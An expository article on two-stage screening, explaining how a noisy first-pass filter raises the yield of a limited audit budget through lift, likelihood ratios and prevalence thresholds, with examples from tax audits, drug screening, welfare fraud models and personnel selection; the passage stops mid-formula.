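# Two-stage screening and verification: how a noisy filter can raise the yield of a limited audit budget

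## The problem: many items and few careful audits

Two-stage screening is a method of searching a large collection for a rare kind of item when there are too many items to check carefully. Every item first gets a quick but unreliable check. An expert then uses the results to choose a small number of items to check carefully. Tax authorities choose returns to examine this way, and chemists choose molecules to test in the laboratory. The method belongs to statistics, and also to epistemology because it concerns how to use a limited capacity for finding things out.

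Take 10,000 items, of which 100 have the property sought, and an inspector with time for 100 careful checks. If she picks her 100 at random, she finds one on average, and in about 36% of attempts she finds none at all. If a flawless first look has already pointed out the right 100, she finds every one of them. A noisy first look leaves her somewhere between 1 and 100. (It can leave her below 1 if its indications run the wrong way, but once she notices this she can turn the list upside down.)

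The 10,000 items are the *pool*, and K is the number of items in it. A *positive* is an item with the property sought, such as a false tax return or a molecule that binds to a certain protein. The *prevalence*, p, is the share of positives in the pool, here 1%. The quick look is the *screen* and the careful check is the *audit*. The inspector can do B audits, which we assume for now are always right. The *oversampling ratio*, K divided by B, is the number of items screened per audit, here 100. Its inverse, the *selection ratio*, is the share of the pool that she audits, here 1%.

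Suppose that with a noisy screen, 20 of the 100 audits turn up a positive. The *hit rate* is then 20%. The *lift* is the hit rate divided by the prevalence, which is 20 here, so each audit finds as many positives on average as twenty random audits would. *Recall*, the share of all positives in the pool that the inspector finds, is also 20%. It equals the hit rate only because this pool holds as many positives as she has audits.

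She can calculate the hit rate from her own results. Recall is harder to know because it depends on how many positives are among the 9,900 items she never checked. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), a statistical paper on filters meant to miss very little, therefore has auditors sample both the items the filter excluded and those it passed before they report recall.

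Random auditing has an expected lift of 1 whatever the size of the pool, so at low prevalence it takes many audits to find each positive. Silcock and Löwe (2026) note in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* that at 1% prevalence, a researcher who labels 1,000 documents at random gets about ten examples of the class she wants. Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, builds a mathematical model on the same two budgets, K screenings and B verifications, with random auditing and perfect screening as its outer limits.

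### The counting ceiling

Some limits on the hit rate follow from counting alone, before anybody asks how good the screen is. The pool holds pK positives. The number the inspector finds is the hit rate times B, and it is also recall times pK. Setting the two equal gives

hit rate = recall × pK/B,

and dividing both sides by p gives

lift = recall × K/B.

The lift is at most the oversampling ratio, K/B, because recall cannot exceed 1. It is also at most 1/p, because the hit rate cannot exceed 1. The hit rate is therefore at most the smaller of 1 and pK/B.

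With 1% prevalence and 100 audits, the limits for pools of different sizes are these:

| Pool size (K) | Positives in the pool | Oversampling ratio (K/B) | Hits expected from random audits | Most hits possible | Highest hit rate | Highest lift | Highest recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10% | 10 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 100% | 100 | 100% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 100% | 100 | 10% |

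The pool of 1,000 contains only ten positives, so even with a perfect screen, 90 of the 100 audits find no positive. Screening 9,000 more items raises the maximum yield from 10 positives to 100 without requiring more audits. Expanding the pool to 100,000 can't improve a perfect screen's yield, because every audit already finds a positive, and it lowers the best possible recall to 10%. A noisy screen falls short of the maximum yield, so a larger pool may still help by offering more strong candidates to choose from.

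These figures are based on a fixed number of positives. If each item instead has an independent 1% chance of being positive, a pool of 10,000 holds 100 positives, give or take about ten, and the average yield of a perfect screen falls to about 96. The average falls because a shortage of positives reduces the inspector's hits, while a surplus can't raise them above 100, the number of audits available.

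Drug discovery calls lift the enrichment factor, and its ceiling causes practical trouble in that field. In virtual screening, a program ranks a library of molecules by how well it predicts each will bind to a target protein, and chemists test the top of the list. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) defines the enrichment factor as the share of active compounds in the top fraction of the list divided by their share in the whole library, which is the hit rate divided by the prevalence. The review *Structure-Based Virtual Screening* gives a maximum equivalent to the counting ceiling: the inverse of the selected fraction, or the inverse of the share of actives when the selected fraction is smaller than that share.

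Developers measure their programs on test sets in which actives are far too common. *An Improved Metric and Benchmark for Assessing the Performance of Virtual Screening* (Brocidiacono, Popov and Tropsha, 2024) points out that DUD-E, a widely used collection of such sets, has on average 61 presumed inactives for each active. Even a perfect program cannot show a lift much above 60 on it. Laboratories regularly use robots to test hundreds of thousands of random compounds, while a virtual screen typically proposes only hundreds for testing. To find as many actives, the virtual screen needs a lift of around 1,000. The counting ceiling allows such a lift only if actives make up no more than one compound in a thousand and the program scores at least a thousand compounds for each one tested.

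Their remedy uses the identity above, that lift equals recall divided by the selection ratio. It estimates recall as the share of known actives that score above a cut-off, and the selection ratio as the share of a separate set of random molecules that do. Because the two sets are separate, nobody has to assemble an enormous library with the right prevalence of actives. For one program on DUD-E, the median lift in the top 0.1% of the list was 42 with the usual formula and 77 with the new one.

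Lifts are also hard to compare between pools. A lift of 10 is the maximum possible in the pool of 1,000 but only a tenth of the maximum in the pool of 10,000. *ES-Screen*, a paper on another virtual-screening method, mainly reports the number of actives found as a percentage of the most that could have been found, because the plain enrichment factor changes with the number of actives in the dataset. That percentage is a fairer measure of the program, but it is less useful to the person paying for the audits, who wants to know how many positives to expect for the money.

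### Finding, counting and deciding

Lift measures success at finding positives. If an inspector instead wants to know how many positives the pool contains, or to classify every item correctly, she should allocate her audits differently.

Suppose a screen accurately rates one item 95% likely to be positive and another 50% likely, and an auditor can check only one of them. If she wants to find positives, she should audit the likelier item, since it gives her a 95% chance of finding one rather than 50%. If she must instead label both items correctly, she should audit the other item, because a guess about it would be wrong half the time. She can label the likelier item positive without an audit and be wrong only 5% of the time.

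*Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) formalizes two goals, finding positives and counting them. Active search aims to find as many positives as possible, while active surveying aims to minimize the variance that remains in the inspector's beliefs about the total. When an inspector searching for positives has one audit left, her best choice is always the item most likely to be positive. With more audits left, another choice can be better if she picks items one at a time and the items resemble each other. Suppose two items are certain to be alike, with a 40% chance that both are positive, and a third, unrelated item has a 50% chance. If she has two audits and starts with the third item, she expects to find 0.9 positives. If she starts with one of the matching items, she can audit the other after a success or the third item after a failure,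 and she expects to find 1.1. Garnett and colleagues prove that the advantage of looking ahead can be arbitrarily large in specially constructed cases. An inspector who must fix all her audits in advance, as in the plain two-stage scheme, can't use early results to choose later items.

To estimate how many positives a pool contains, an inspector needs to audit items chosen with known probabilities, and the simplest way is to choose them at random. Auditing only the top of the list can overstate the total. In the example, those audits found 20 positives among 100 items, and applying that rate to the whole pool would suggest 2,000 positives when there are 100. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how the US Internal Revenue Service separates estimation from collection. To estimate how much tax goes unpaid, the agency examines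 about 15,000 returns a year, drawn at random within groups of taxpayers. It audits high-risk returns separately to collect unpaid tax and does not use those audits in the estimate.

Deciding about every item usually means training a classifier, a program that labels the documents nobody has read. The common approach is to audit the items nearest the classifier's decision boundary, where its estimated probability is close to one half. The argument from the two items above supports this when the probabilities are accurate. Silcock and Löwe tested what happens when they are not. They trained classifiers to detect hate speech against religious groups in social media comments. Such hate speech made up 1.34% of the training data, and every positive example in the starting set concerned Muslims. The classifier trained on boundary items recognised only 2% of the test comments that attacked other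 religions, while one trained on the items least like those already labelled recognised 55%. Even so, fewer than a fifth of the comments flagged by each classifier were truly positive. Auditing near the boundary improves a classifier on the kinds of positive already in its training data, but it can miss an entire kind that the classifier confidently labels negative.

### Group testing and acceptance sampling

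Two older problems in statistics also concern many items and scarce tests, and it is easy to confuse them with two-stage screening.

Group testing began with the American draft in the Second World War, when the authorities wanted to keep men with syphilis out of the army. Dorfman (1943), in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, proposed mixing blood from several men and running one laboratory test on the mixture. A negative result clears the whole group. After a positive result the laboratory retests each man in it. For groups of n men the expected number of tests per man is

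1/n + 1 − (1 − p)^n,

where 1/n is each man's share of the group test and the rest is the probability that his group needs retesting. At 1% prevalence the best group size is 11, and the formula gives 0.196, so that 10,000 men need about 1,960 tests instead of 10,000. The saving shrinks as the disease becomes more common. At 15% prevalence the best scheme still takes 72% as many tests as individual testing, and at 30% it takes 99%.

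Dorfman's method needs no first look at each person, because one costly test covers many people at once. A tax auditor cannot pool eleven returns into a single audit, so any saving must come from a cheap first check that tells the returns apart. Dorfman also wanted to find every infected man, whereas an auditor with 100 audits may have to leave most positives undetected.

A bound from group testing indicates how much information a screen has to contribute. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019) derive it in *Group Testing* by counting. A series of T yes-or-no tests has 2^T possible patterns of results, and each possible set of positives needs its own pattern, so T must be at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible sets. Identifying 100 positives among 10,000 items therefore takes at least 804 tests, however the tester groups the items. If an inspector identifies all 100 with only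 100 yes-or-no audits, most of the necessary information came from her screen.

Acceptance sampling judges a batch as a whole and does not sort the individual items. Dorfman drew this distinction in his opening paragraph: a manufacturer can often examine a sample and reject the whole lot if too much of the sample is defective, but this does not weed out the individual defective units. The US military used the method for bullets during the Second World War, since testing every bullet would have left none to ship. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the American standards institute's statistics handbook, stresses that the purpose is to decide whether the lot is likely to be acceptable, not to estimate its quality. The current international standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), adds an economic purpose, which is to use the threat of rejection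 to press the producer to keep average quality up while limiting the buyer's risk of accepting an occasional poor lot.

Suppose the buyer of 10,000 parts tests 100 at random and accepts the lot if at most two are defective. She accepts about 92% of lots with 1% defective parts and about 12% of lots with 5%. This rule may suit her purpose, but when she accepts a lot with 100 defective parts, she has found one of them on average and accepts the other 99.

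Random samples also work poorly when a batch contains a small, fixed number of faults. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) studies this for AI-generated texts such as summaries, where a checker verifies a random sample of the factual claims before the text is used. Partial checking is least informative when a text is largely correct but has a few hidden errors, and those errors are easier to miss in longer texts. If a text contains five false claims, a random check of 50 claims misses all five about 3% of the time when the text has 100 claims, and about 77% of the time when it has 1,000.

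## Prevalence and the value of a flag

The 20% hit rate in the inspector's example was an assumption. We can calculate such a rate, starting with the simplest screen, which either flags an item or doesn't. The inspector audits flagged items first. If there are more than she can audit, she picks among them at random, since she has no reason to prefer one to another. Her expected hit rate is then the share of flagged items that are positive, which doctors call the positive predictive value.

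The screen's *sensitivity* is the share of positives it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of negatives it flags. (Medical papers usually replace the false-positive rate with the specificity, which is one minus that rate.) Suppose the sensitivity is 80%, the false-positive rate is 5%, and the pool again holds 100 positives among 10,000 items. The screen flags 80 of the 100 positives and 495 of the 9,900 negatives, so about 14% of the 575 flagged items are positive.

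So 100 audits of flagged items yield about 14 hits on average, compared with one from 100 random audits. The chance of finding no hits falls from about 36% to less than one in a million.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The calculation is easier to repeat with odds, the number of positives for each negative. Before screening, the odds are p/(1 − p), which is 1 to 99 at 1% prevalence. Among flagged items, the positives make up a share of the pool equal to sensitivity × p, and the negatives a share equal to false-positive rate × (1 − p). Dividing one by the other gives

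odds after a flag = p/(1 − p) × L, where L = sensitivity / false-positive rate.

This is Bayes' rule, and L is the *likelihood ratio* of a flag, which is how many times more probable a flag is for a positive than for a negative. Here L is 80/5, or 16. A flag raises the odds that an item is positive from 1:99 to 16:99, which is a probability of 16/115, or 13.9%. The absence of a flag has a likelihood ratio of 20/95, or about 0.21, and lowers the probability from 1% to 0.21%.

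The rule also gives the L needed to reach a target hit rate at a given prevalence. A hit rate of 20% at 1% prevalence, as in the opening example, needs an L of about 25. For half of the flagged items to be positive, L must be 99 at 1% prevalence and 999 at 0.1%.

When positives are rare, the easiest way to raise L is usually to lower the false-positive rate. If the screen in the example caught every positive, L would rise only from 16 to 20 and the hit rate from 14% to 17%. Halving the false-positive rate to 2.5% would double L to 32 and raise the hit rate to 24%. *Pen-Based Graphomotor Measures for Early Identification of Attention-Related Difficulties in Preschool Children*, a review of drawing and handwriting measures, considers a hypothetical test with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate. At the 4.2% to 5.0% prevalence it cites for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, only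 about 28% to 32% of the flagged children would have the disorder. The screen in the example misses more positives than this test, but because its L is 16 rather than 9, its hit rate at 5% prevalence would be 46%.

### How large a pool is worth flagging

In a small pool, the screen may flag fewer items than the inspector can audit. At 1% prevalence it flags 5.75% of the pool, so in a pool of 1,000 it flags about 57 items, eight of them positive. She spends her remaining 43 or so audits on unflagged items and can expect only about 0.1 more hits.

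As the pool grows, flagged items take up more of her budget, until at about 1,740 items they fill it. Her expected yield is then about 14 hits, and it stays there. With 10,000 or a million items to screen she would have more flagged items to choose from, but each would still have the same 14% chance of being positive. (A screen with graded scores can go on improving the yield, because a larger pool contains more items with very high scores.)

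The pool size at which flagged items fill the audit budget is that budget divided by the share of items flagged:

K = B / [sensitivity × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p)].

### Lift and absolute gain

The next table shows results for the same screen at other prevalences, assuming 100 audits and a pool large enough to supply 100 flagged items. The prevalence column also gives the expected number of hits from 100 random audits, and the hit-rate column gives the expected number from 100 audits of flagged items.

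| Prevalence | Share of pool flagged | Hit rate among flagged items | Lift | Gain in percentage points | Pool that fills 100 audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 1.6% | 15.8 | 1.5 | 1,970 |
| 1% | 5.75% | 13.9% | 13.9 | 12.9 | 1,740 |
| 10% | 12.5% | 64% | 6.4 | 54 | 800 |
| 20% | 20% | 80% | 4 | 60 | 500 |
| 50% | 42.5% | 94% | 1.9 | 44 | 235 |

Lift is greatest when positives are rarest. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

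1/lift = p + (1 − p)/L.

As p approaches zero, the lift rises towards L, so this screen can multiply the hit rate by at most 16, however many items it covers. As p grows, the first term dominates and the lift falls towards 1/p, the counting ceiling. At 50% prevalence, even a perfect screen could only double the hit rate.

The gain in percentage points behaves differently. It is small at 0.1% prevalence, where multiplying almost nothing by 16 still gives very little, and it shrinks again at high prevalence, where random audits already do well. It peaks where a small rise in prevalence raises the hit rate by exactly as much. Setting the derivative of the hit rate, L/[1 + p(L − 1)]², equal to 1 gives

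p = 1/(1 + √L).

For L = 16, the flag adds the most percentage points to the hit rate when prevalence is 20%. The odds before the flag are then 1 to 4, and the flag multiplies them by 16 to make 4 to 1, so the hit rate rises from 20% to 80%. In general, if the gain peaks at prevalence p, the flag raises the hit rate there from p to 1 − p.

Which measure matters depends on what is fixed. An inspector with 100 audits to spend cares about the gain, since the screen brings her 60 extra hits at 20% prevalence and only 1.5 at 0.1%. If she must instead find a certain number of positives, the lift tells her how far the screen reduces the work. At 0.1% prevalence she needs about 63 audits for each positive instead of 1,000, a saving of more than 900. At 20% she needs 1.25 instead of 5. (Inspectors who rarely meet a positive may also start to overlook them, a problem that these figures leave out.)

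Likely prevalence can differ greatly between fields that use similar methods. *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?* treats laboratory research as a diagnostic machine that tests clinical hypotheses. It puts the share of true hypotheses very low for Alzheimer's disease, where researchers have few well-developed hypotheses, and probably higher for haemophilia, whose causes they understand well. If experiments in both fields had the same L, a positive result would be right more often in haemophilia research, but it would raise the probability that a hypothesis is true by a larger factor in Alzheimer's research.

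In medicine, the prevalence 1/(1 + √L) is called the prevalence threshold. *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* (Balayla, 2020) defines this threshold as the point where the curve of a test's hit rate against prevalence bends most sharply. *Theorems on the Geometric Definition of the Positive Likelihood Ratio (LR+)* (2020) gives a formula for it that reduces to 1/(1 + √L). The two definitions agree because the curve is part of a hyperbola, and its sharpest bend comes where its slope is 1.

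Above the threshold, the hit rate falls more slowly than the prevalence. With L = 16, halving the prevalence from 50% to 25% lowers the hit rate only from 94% to 84%, while halving it from 1% to 0.5% nearly halves the hit rate, from 13.9% to 7.4%. Balayla points out that a successful screening programme can lower its own hit rate, because finding and curing a disease reduces its prevalence. He calls this the screening paradox. Suppose the inspector could audit all 575 flagged items in her pool and removed the 80 positives. If she then screened the remaining items again, with errors independent of those in the first screening, only about 3% of the new flags would be right.

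*On the Formalism of The Screening Paradox* (2020) describes the threshold as the prevalence below which screening tests "start to fail". That description is misleading for someone choosing what to audit, because a flag can raise the yield by a larger factor below the threshold than at it. The paper's example is a nasal swab test for COVID-19 with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, which gives a threshold of 9.3%. At 1% prevalence, only about half of the people who test positive are infected, but that is 49 times the rate among people chosen at random. At the threshold, the same ratio is less than 10.

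### When most flags are false

The screen in the main example looks poor because 86% of its flags are false. The example's sensitivity, false-positive rate and prevalence come from an argument against screening in Colquhoun (2014), *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*. Colquhoun says these figures are close to those of a proposed rapid test for mild cognitive impairment. He finds the same 575 positive results in 10,000 people, calls the share of false ones "disastrously high" and concludes that the test is "clearly useless".

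His warning is mainly for scientists who treat a statistically significant result as a discovery. If only 10% of the effects they test for are real, and their experiments have the same error rates as this screen, 36% of their significant results are false and 64% are true, the same as the hit rate in the table. The warning also holds for anyone who treats a flag as a finding, but not for an inspector who audits flagged items before drawing conclusions, because her audits reveal the false flags.

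Psychologists had met the problem much earlier. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, held that the tests clinicians use to classify patients and decide on their treatment must allow more correct decisions than base rates (the prevalence of each condition) alone. They complained that reports on tests almost never gave base rates, so readers usually couldn't tell whether a test met this standard. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, they also noticed that colleagues tended to confuse the sensitivity of a sign with the probability that a patient who shows it has the condition. In the main example, the sensitivity is 80% and the probability is 14%.

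The screen fails their standard at 1% prevalence. Labeling all 10,000 items negative gets 9,900 right, while labeling flagged items positive and the rest negative gets only 9,485 right. When positives are the minority, using the flags beats labeling everything negative only if a flagged item is more likely positive than not, which requires the prevalence p to exceed 1/(1 + L), or 5.9% here. At 10% prevalence the screen meets the standard, with 93.5% of labels correct, compared with 90% for labeling everything negative.

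Meehl and Rosen's standard is a good one for a clinician who has to act on the test result itself. But an inspector's purpose is to find positives, and labelling everything negative finds none. She is going to do 100 audits anyway and needs to decide which items to audit, so the right comparison is with random auditing. Auditing flagged items finds about 14 positives, compared with about 1 for random audits. Screening followed by audits also meets Meehl and Rosen's standard. If she labels every item negative except the positives she confirms, she makes about 86 mistakes in 10,000 items. She would make 99 with random audits and 100 with no audits.

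The reply depends on the number of audits being fixed. Where every flag leads to a careful examination, as in many medical programmes, the number of flags also sets the number of examinations. The example would then require 575 examinations, 495 of them of people without the condition. Each is still about 14 times as likely to find a case as an examination of a randomly chosen person, but examining nobody is now also an option. Colquhoun mentions that one could object even to a perfect dementia test because there are no useful treatments, and a high lift does not address that objection.

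Some public agencies measure their screens against random checks. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to flag possibly fraudulent requests for advance payments of a welfare benefit. Staff review the flagged requests mixed with a random control group, without being told that the model referred a request or what risk it assigned. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as the control sample in 2024–25, a lift of about 3. The department estimates that fraud and error made up at most £60 million of the £800 million it advanced that year, or 7.5%. If no more than that share of requests were fraudulent, the model's L is between 3 and about 3.6 by Bayes' rule. This is far below the 16 in the main example, but three reviews of flagged requests still find about as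 much fraud as nine random reviews.

Rotterdam did worse with a model that ranked people on welfare by their risk of fraud. Between 2017 and 2021, the city chose people near the top of the ranking for investigation. In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, an investigation for the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues found internal documents in which the city judged the model only 50% more accurate than random selection. Read as a lift, that is 1.5, or three cases for every two that random investigation would find. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist, called the model's performance "essentially random guessing" after reviewing a graph of it for the journalists.

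Even a lift of 1.5 produces fewer fruitless investigations than choosing the same number of people at random. But that is a small gain for a system that also changes who gets investigated. The model gave higher risk scores to parents, young people and women, among others, while random selection would have spread the investigations evenly. Some investigations involved home visits in which officials reportedly searched laundry and counted toothbrushes.

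### When a larger pool is a worse pool

So far, prevalence has been the same however large the pool. In practice, people often enlarge a pool by adding items from a less promising source. A tax office might start with returns from a trade known for fraud and then add everyone else's.

Suppose the inspector has 1,000 items with a prevalence of 5%, and the same screen with L = 16. The screen flags 40 of the 50 positives and about 47 of the 950 negatives, so about 46% of the flagged items are positive. Her 100 audits are enough to check every flagged item, and she finds about 40 positives.

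She now adds 9,000 items from a source where only 0.1% are positive. The screen flags about seven of the nine new positives and about 450 of the new negatives. The combined pool has about 544 flagged items, of which about 47, or 9%, are positive. If she picks 100 of these at random, she finds about nine positives instead of 40. She finds fewer even though the pool contains more positives and the screen is no worse, because most of the flagged items are now false flags from the new source.

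She can prevent this by letting an item's source count towards its score. Source is evidence in the same way as a flag. In the combined pool, a positive is about 8.9 times as likely as a negative to come from the original 1,000 items. If the screen's error rates are the same for both sources, she can multiply the two likelihood ratios:

odds for a flagged original item = 59/9,941 × 8.9 × 16 ≈ 0.84,

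which brings back the 46%. The four kinds of item then rank as follows:

| Item | Probability of being positive |
|---|---|
| Flagged, original source | 46% |
| Flagged, added source | 1.6% |
| Not flagged, original source | 1.1% |
| Not flagged, added source | 0.02% |

She audits the flagged original items first and spends her dozen or so remaining audits on flagged items from the added source. Her expected yield is again about 40, very slightly higher than before she enlarged the pool. If she knows the sources and their prevalences, extra items can't lower her expected yield, because she can choose not to audit them, but she may still waste money screening them.

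A familiar medical example of dilution involves the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test for cognitive impairment. Impairment is much less common among patients in general practice than in specialist clinics, and *MMSE in primary care practice* attributes much of the test's weaker performance in general practice to this lower base rate. It states that both positive and negative results are less reliable there, but a lower base rate alone would make negative results more reliable. If negative results are also less reliable, the test's error rates must have changed, perhaps because impaired patients in general practice have milder symptoms. The inspector would then need a separate L for each source, as well as a separate prevalence.

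The DWP found signs that a flag from its model is less likely to lead to confirmed fraud in some groups than in others. The model flagged requests from some age groups more often than those from claimants aged 35 to 44, but staff confirmed fraud in a smaller share of the flagged cases. It also flagged foreign nationals more often than British nationals, though staff rejected similar shares of the flagged requests in both groups. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* describes claimants aged 45 and over and foreign nationals as over-referred. The department decided to retrain the model.

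When the source is a group of people, though, the law may forbid the inspector to use it. Rotterdam's model used how well people spoke Dutch as an input. Braun and colleagues report that the Netherlands Institute of Human Rights considers it indirect discrimination by origin to select people as high-risk based on language.

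## Ranking items by score and auditing the top

A flag divides items into only two groups, but many screens give each item a number, called its *score*. The inspector can then rank the whole pool by score and audit from the top down.

### Why the top of the list is the best choice

Suppose the scores are accurate probabilities, so that 30% of the items with a score of 0.3 are positive. If the inspector audits B items, her expected number of hits is the sum of their scores. Replacing an item that has a score of 0.1 with one that has a score of 0.3 raises that sum by 0.2. She can keep making such replacements until she has the B items with the highest scores, so no other choice can have a higher expected yield.

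You states the result as a theorem. If η(1) is the highest probability in the pool, η(2) the second highest and so on, then for any way of choosing B items

expected hits ≤ E[η(1) + η(2) + … + η(B)],

where E is the average over the scores that the screen might produce. Auditing the top B items reaches this limit exactly. In simulated pools of 10,000 items at 1% prevalence, with screens ranging from barely better than chance to strong, the formula closely predicted the gain from auditing the top of the list.

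The inspector can also use the same sum to forecast how many positives she will find. If the probabilities of her 100 chosen items add up to 30 and she finds only 10 positives, the screen's probabilities are almost certainly too high. They may still be good enough for choosing what to audit, because that only requires ranking the items correctly. If the screen doubled every item's odds, the same items would be at the top.

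Even the order within the top B doesn't matter when she audits all of them. *A review on ranking problems in statistical learning* (2019) calls finding the best items the weak ranking problem, to distinguish it from the harder task of also putting them in the right order.

Similarity between items doesn't change the expected number of hits, provided each item's probability accounts for everything the screen has shown. But it can make the actual number much less predictable. If the top 100 items are near-copies, with an 18% chance that all are positive and an 82% chance that none are, the expected number of hits is 18, but the inspector will usually find none.

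The rule also treats all positives as equally valuable and all audits as equally costly. A tax auditor who wants to recover money should prefer a 10% chance of £50,000 to a 40% chance of £5,000, since the expected amounts are £5,000 and £2,000.

### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson reached the same ranking in 1933 while studying how to choose between two hypotheses. *A flexible model-free prediction-based framework for feature ranking* (2019) restates their lemma, which concerns an observation x with probability density p₀(x) under the first hypothesis and p₁(x) under the second. The best test accepts the second hypothesis when the ratio p₁(x)/p₀(x) exceeds a cut-off. For a given limit on how often a test wrongly accepts the second hypothesis, this test detects it most often when it is true.

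In a screen, p₀ is the distribution of scores among negatives and p₁ is the distribution among positives, so p₁/p₀ is the likelihood ratio of a score. For example, among all rules that select at most 5% of the negatives, taking every item with a likelihood ratio above some cut-off selects the most positives.

Bayes' rule connects this to the exchange argument. An item's odds of being positive are p/(1 − p) times its likelihood ratio. When the prevalence is the same for every item, a higher likelihood ratio means a higher probability of being positive, so the inspector can rank the pool without knowing the prevalence. (If her items come from sources with different prevalences, she must first multiply each item's likelihood ratio by the prior odds for its source.) Neyman and Pearson's statistician uses the same ranking as the inspector, but stops when she has used up her allowance of false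 positives rather than when she runs out of audits.

Ranking by the raw score gives this list only if a higher score always means a higher likelihood ratio, and this condition can fail among the highest scores.

### A worked example with normal scores

Suppose 1% of the items in a pool are positive. Negatives' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and positives' scores follow one with mean 1.5 and the same standard deviation. An average positive then scores higher than about 93% of negatives, but negatives are 99 times as common, so many of them also score above 1.5.

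The likelihood ratio of a score x in this example is

L(x) = exp(1.5x − 1.125),

which doubles whenever the score rises by about 0.46. It always increases with the score, so the inspector should audit the highest scores.

Suppose she has 10,000 items and 100 audits. To find her hit rate, we need the threshold t that 1% of the pool exceeds. Let Q(t) be the share of a standard normal distribution above t. Positives score 1.5 higher, so a share Q(t − 1.5) of them exceeds t, and the threshold satisfies

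0.01 × Q(t − 1.5) + 0.99 × Q(t) = 0.01.

A threshold of 2 lets through 2.6% of the pool, which is too much, and a threshold of 2.5 lets through 0.8%, which is too little. The right threshold is about 2.40. It lets through 18.4% of the positives and 0.82% of the negatives, or about 18 positives and 82 negatives, so her hit rate is 18%.

The same calculation for other oversampling ratios gives the following results. The pool sizes assume 100 audits, so the percentage hit rate is also the expected number of hits.

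| Oversampling ratio (K/B) | Pool size | Threshold | Hit rate | Chance that the last item audited is positive | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.31 | 6% | 2% | 58% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.40 | 18% | 11% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 3.24 | 41% | 30% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 3.98 | 66% | 56% | 0.7% |

This screen keeps improving the yield as the pool grows, whereas the flag with a likelihood ratio of 16 could never give a hit rate above 14% at this prevalence. At an oversampling ratio of 100,000, the hit rate is about 83%. But each extra hit takes more screenings as the pool grows. Increasing the pool from 1,000 items to 10,000 adds about 13 hits for 9,000 more screenings, while increasing it from 100,000 to a million adds about 25 hits for 900,000 more.

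The last item audited is always less likely to be positive than the average audited item. With 10,000 items, the hundredth audit has an 11% chance of finding a positive, compared with an average of 18% across the first hundred. An inspector deciding whether to do one more audit should use the 11% figure, which is still eleven times the chance for a random audit.

The last row of the table calls for caution because it relies on the normal curve for extreme scores. In a pool of a million, the curve predicts that only about 34 of the 990,000 negatives will score above 3.98. If another hundred negatives had very high scores for a reason the curve doesn't account for, most of the inspector's audits could go to them.

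### The Taylor–Russell tables

Personnel psychologists have made this kind of calculation since the 1930s. An employer tests job applicants, hires those with the highest scores and later finds out which of them are satisfactory. In 1939, H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables of the employer's hit rate, the share of hired people who will be satisfactory. The employer looks it up using the base rate (the prevalence of satisfactory people), the selection ratio and the test's *validity*, r, the correlation between test scores and job performance.

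O'Reilly's *The Taylor-Russell Tables* reproduces the table for a base rate of 5%. With a validity of zero, 5% of those hired are satisfactory however selective the employer is. With a validity of 0.15, 7% are satisfactory when the employer hires the top fifth of applicants, and 9% when it hires the top twentieth. So a very weak test can nearly double the share of satisfactory hires if the employer is able to turn away 95% of applicants.

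The tables assume that scores and performance have a joint normal distribution. Each follows a bell curve, average performance rises in a straight line with the score, and performance varies equally widely around that line at every score. *Taylor Russell Tables*, a short program in the R language, makes the assumption explicit. It calculates the probability that an applicant is above both the hiring cut-off and the performance cut-off. Dividing by the selection ratio gives the hit rate. When both cut-offs are at the average, that probability has a simple formula:

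1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π).

If the correlation r between score and job performance is 0.5, one third of applicants are both hired and satisfactory. Since the employer hires half the applicants, two thirds of those hired are satisfactory, compared with half under random hiring. If the employer hires only the top 5% by score, 88% of those hired are satisfactory.

The published tables start at a prevalence of 5%, but the same model works for rarer positives. When prevalence and the selection ratio are both 1%, a validity of 0.3 gives a hit rate of about 6%, 0.5 gives 13% and 0.6 gives 19%. The normal-score screen above has a hit rate of 18%, so it performs about as well as a test with a validity of 0.6.

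That is a very good test by the standards of psychology. The meta-analysis *Validity of constructed‐response situational judgement tests in health professions education*, which uses the Taylor–Russell model to interpret its results, cites a survey of more than 140,000 published effect sizes. Their median correlation was 0.16, and three quarters were below 0.32. But even with a correlation of 0.3, an inspector who audits the top 1% finds almost six times as many positives as one who audits the same number of items at random.

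Selecting the top-scoring items improves the yield less when positives are already common. *Dimensionality and predictive validity of the HAM-Nat* evaluates a natural-science test for admission to medical school, where about 70% of students would succeed in the first two years without any selection. The study estimates that admitting only the top half of applicants would raise this to between 80% and 82%, and admitting only the top quarter to between 83% and 86%. Even for the top quarter, the lift is only about 1.2. The improvement is more impressive for a medical school worried about failures, because the same selection would cut the failure rate from 30% to about 16%.

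Employers often don't know which numbers to look up. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* points out that an institution that admits only high scorers can't observe the base rate, because it never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. The success rate among those admitted overestimates the base rate, just as the hit rate at the top of an inspector's list overestimates the rate for the whole list.

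A common shortcut can also go badly wrong when positives are rare. *Tests, Decisions and Outcomes*, a teaching text on selection, gives the share of applicants who are both selected and satisfactory as

BR × SR + r × √[BR(1 − BR) × SR(1 − SR)],

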